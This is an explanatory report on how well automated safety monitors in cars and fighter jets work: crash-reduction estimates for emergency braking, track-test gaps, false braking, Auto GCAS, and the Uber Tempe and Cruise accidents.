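The most widely deployed monitor of the kind described here is automatic emergency braking, which supervises a human driver instead of a learned controller. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, helped broker a pledge by 20 carmakers to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so for vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The pledge set a low standard, which many current systems far exceed. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, the brakes had to reduce the car's speed by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both.

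### How many crashes emergency braking prevents

Crash reports cover only crashes that happened, so researchers have to estimate how many a monitor prevents. The largest US study to estimate this comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states.

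They could not simply compare crash totals, because they did not know how far each car had travelled. Instead, they used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of exposure to traffic. In simplified form, the estimate is:

reduction = 1 − (Sₑ/Cₑ) / (Sᵤ/Cᵤ)

S is the number of crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead, and C is the number in which another vehicle ran into the car. The subscripts distinguish cars equipped with emergency braking from unequipped cars. If each group is hit 1,000 times, but unequipped cars hit others 1,000 times and equipped cars hit others 500 times, the estimated reduction is 50%. The full analysis also adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the age of the car.

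| Type of crash | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All front-to-rear crashes | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Front-to-rear, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Front-to-rear, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and similar, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |

The last row covers pedestrian emergency braking, a version of the system that also detects people outside vehicles. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes rose from 45.5% for cars of model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023. PARTS suggests that the benefit is smaller for the most serious crashes because they can involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems are not designed to handle.

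These figures measure the effect of buying a car with the equipment, not the monitor's detection rate. Every car with emergency braking also had a collision warning, so drivers who braked after a warning prevented some of the crashes. Other drivers may have turned the system off, and the data do not show whether it was on when a car crashed. The figures also combine cars that use only a camera with cars that use a camera and radar, so they do not show which design works better.

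PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that equipped cars make up an unusually large share of the cars that hit a vehicle ahead in conditions that include curved roads, wintry surfaces and older drivers. On a curve, the sensors may have trouble determining which vehicle is in the car's path. On ice, even a correctly timed alarm may not prevent a crash, because the car needs much more distance to stop. The crash reports cannot separate these two explanations, and PARTS presents the results as associations that need further study.

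### Why cars do better on the test track

The original IIHS test used an inflatable dummy car and speeds of 12 and 25 mph. By the end of 2022, every vehicle tested received the top rating, according to Cars.com's *New IIHS Crash-Prevention Test Shows Gaps in Active Safety for Small SUVs*. Yet PARTS estimates a reduction of only about half for cars from around that time.

The cars on the track used their own sensors, so unrealistic sensor signals cannot explain this gap. It must come from other differences, such as speed, obstacle type, weather and whether drivers left the system on. A simulator that reproduced every sensor perfectly would give equally misleading results if it contained only the old test's scenarios.

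Speed alone made a large difference in tests by the motoring organization AAA for *Braking Bad* (2022). F&I and Showroom reports that the cars avoided a rear-end collision in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph but only six of 20 at 40 mph. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop from 30 mph and almost 27 metres from 40 mph, so the monitor has to detect the obstacle from much further away. A late alarm still had some value, because braking reduced the impact speed by 62%, to about 15 mph, in the 40 mph runs that ended in a crash. A score that counts only avoided collisions would leave out this benefit.

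The same cars failed every intersection test, in which another car either crossed their path or approached as they turned left. By 2026 the systems had improved, but only in some situations. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that four new models avoided collisions in standardized intersection tests, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. A buyer could not have predicted these crashes from the standardized results, even though the scenario had changed only slightly.

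IIHS has since replaced its old test with one that uses higher speeds and adds motorcycle and semitrailer targets. Only three of the first ten small SUVs tested did well. In IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025), 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings, and IIHS puts the share at more than 77% for the 2026 models tested so far. Carmakers evidently respond to tests. This makes the roads safer if the new scenarios are the dangerous ones, but scores can also rise faster than safety in untested situations. Progress also varies by vehicle type. Claims Journal's *Cargo Vans, Work Pickups Struggled in IIHS Crash Avoidance Tests* (2026) reports that poor and marginal ratings were common among the vans and heavy pickups tested.

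The US government has adopted a much stricter standard that requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The agency's preliminary tests had shown that 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

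### Needless braking

A false alarm from emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision, the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent. NHTSA (2022) opened an inquiry into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints, six of which mentioned a crash. According to Automotive Fleet, some drivers described large drops in speed with nothing in the way. By the time NHTSA (2024) moved the inquiry to a more detailed stage and added later models, it had linked 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents to the alleged defect. NHTSA did not conclude in either document that the cars were defective.

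Complaints are a poor measure of the false alarm rate. In a similar investigation of about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, NHTSA had received 106 reports directly and the manufacturer had received 412. Without duplicates, the total was 475, or about one report for every 620 vehicles. NHTSA had directly received less than a quarter of these. Many drivers probably reported nothing, and the total does not measure how far the cars had travelled or how often the system braked correctly. In its 2026 proposal, NHTSA asks for more data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

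Needless braking can also distort the estimate of crashes prevented. PARTS assumes that emergency braking does not affect how often other vehicles hit a car from behind. Suppose needless braking causes 50 extra crashes of this kind among the equipped cars in the example above. Cₑ rises from 1,000 to 1,050, and the estimated reduction rises from 50% to 52.4%, so the false alarms would make the system look more effective. The number of reported crashes is small compared with the hundreds of thousands in the PARTS data, so the real distortion may be slight, but the method cannot detect it.

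### A monitor that puts avoiding collisions last

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a monitor that takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to fly into the ground. Its designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test*).

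Preventing crashes into the ground is Auto GCAS's purpose, but it comes last among the system's priorities because fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground deliberately. A system that pulled up too early could ruin an attack or put the aircraft in new danger, and pilots would soon turn it off. Auto GCAS therefore intervenes only when further delay would make the recovery unsafe. To determine this, it repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. The pilot can override it.

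The monitor can wait this long because the fallback is fast and predictable. It also needs little information about its surroundings. The ground does not move and its shape is already on the map, so the system avoids much of the conflict between tolerance and sensitivity found in monitors that must recognize obstacles. It still depends on the accuracy of the map and of the aircraft's estimated position. A simulation that used the true position and terrain would allow recoveries closer to the ground than a real aircraft could safely attempt.

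The US Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving at least ten F-16s since it entered service in 2014. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive. Such a rescue is much stronger evidence that a system prevented a crash than a car that braked and did not crash, because the flight recorder shows where the aircraft was heading and an unconscious pilot could not have recovered it. But a count of rescues leaves out the aircraft the system failed to save and the times it intervened unnecessarily, so it cannot confirm that the designers achieved their first two priorities.

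### Uber in Tempe: a delay to limit false alarms

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's response in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

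| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object by radar and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified the object as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified it as unknown and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Classified it as a bicycle in the car's lane and recognized the danger |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

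Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road, and predicted that she would stay still or continue along the next lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers deliberately added the last second of delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After detecting an emergency, the car waited one second, during which the software could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. If moderate braking could no longer prevent a collision after the wait, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. The operator, who was the fallback, had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Uber had also disabled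 Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was in control.

Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was travelling at about 19 m/s and was 23 metres from Herzberg. Even if it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set, it would have needed 26 metres to stop. It would have hit Herzberg at about 14 mph instead of 39 mph, or somewhat faster because brakes take time to build up force. Classification errors had already used up most of the time the car had to respond before the delay began.

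The car failed the criterion that an alarm must come early enough for corrective action. A simulation that fed ground truth to the software would probably have hidden both faults. With the correct category and an unbroken record of Herzberg's movement, the car could have recognized the danger up to 5.6 seconds ahead, at a distance of about 110 metres. The one-second delay would have used 20 metres and braking about 28, so the car would have stopped in time and earned a perfect score with the delay still in place.

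A simulation that ran the complete perception software and used ground truth only for scoring could have exposed the problem. But someone would have had to include a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk, and the simulated sensor data would have had to cause the same errors in the software.

After the accident, Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. This suggests that disabling the system removed a valuable second monitor, but the result depends on how well the simulation reproduced what Volvo's sensors would have detected at night.

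### Cruise in San Francisco: the wrong kind of collision

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

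Exponent found that the car had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The software's response depended on the type of collision. After a minor side impact, pulling over can be safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but with a person underneath, the car should have stayed where it was. Because of the misclassification, the monitor selected the wrong fallback, which then worked as designed.

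This was a failure of correctness that the limits of observable data do not fully explain. A camera on the left side of the car showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person. A better monitor could therefore have made a better choice with the same sensors. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

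A simulator computes exactly where two objects touch and where each one is afterwards. If the monitor had received this information, it would have classified the collision correctly, and its score would not have shown the fault. Even a simulation with realistic inputs could have failed to reveal it. In this accident, the monitor made its critical mistake after the car had stopped, and developers testing whether a monitor predicts collisions have no reason to continue a run after the first impact.

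### Failures too rare for field data

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023. It estimated in its recall report that, without an update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such collisions happen at random, on average once every 10 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of experiencing one, or about 300 million miles at the lower rate. A company that relied on field data to find the fault would probably find it only after somebody got hurt.

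Most missed alarms cause no crash and leave no record. If Herzberg had crossed the road two seconds earlier, Uber's software might have misclassified her just as often, but there would have been no collision for the NTSB to investigate. The number of crashes therefore depends on luck and other people's reactions as well as on the monitor's reliability.

Severe crashes are also too rare for some statistical questions, even in very large datasets. PARTS could not produce a reliable estimate for fatal crashes alone, despite having data on more than half a million front-to-rear crashes. Its data stop in 2023, so a report published in late 2025 cannot cover the systems in the newest cars. Estimates for older systems may not apply to them, as the experiments with retrained controllers showed.

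A low crash rate for a whole fleet does not show how well its monitors work. IIHS found in July 2026 that the driverless cars of Waymo, another robotaxi company, had crash rates 68% lower than those of human drivers. This is direct evidence about the safety of the complete system, which matters most to the public. But the same rate could result from a very good driving system with a poor monitor or from a weaker driving system with a good one. To tell them apart, investigators would need the company's records of what each car detected and when its monitor raised an alarm. IIHS calls for better safety tracking as driverless cars spread.
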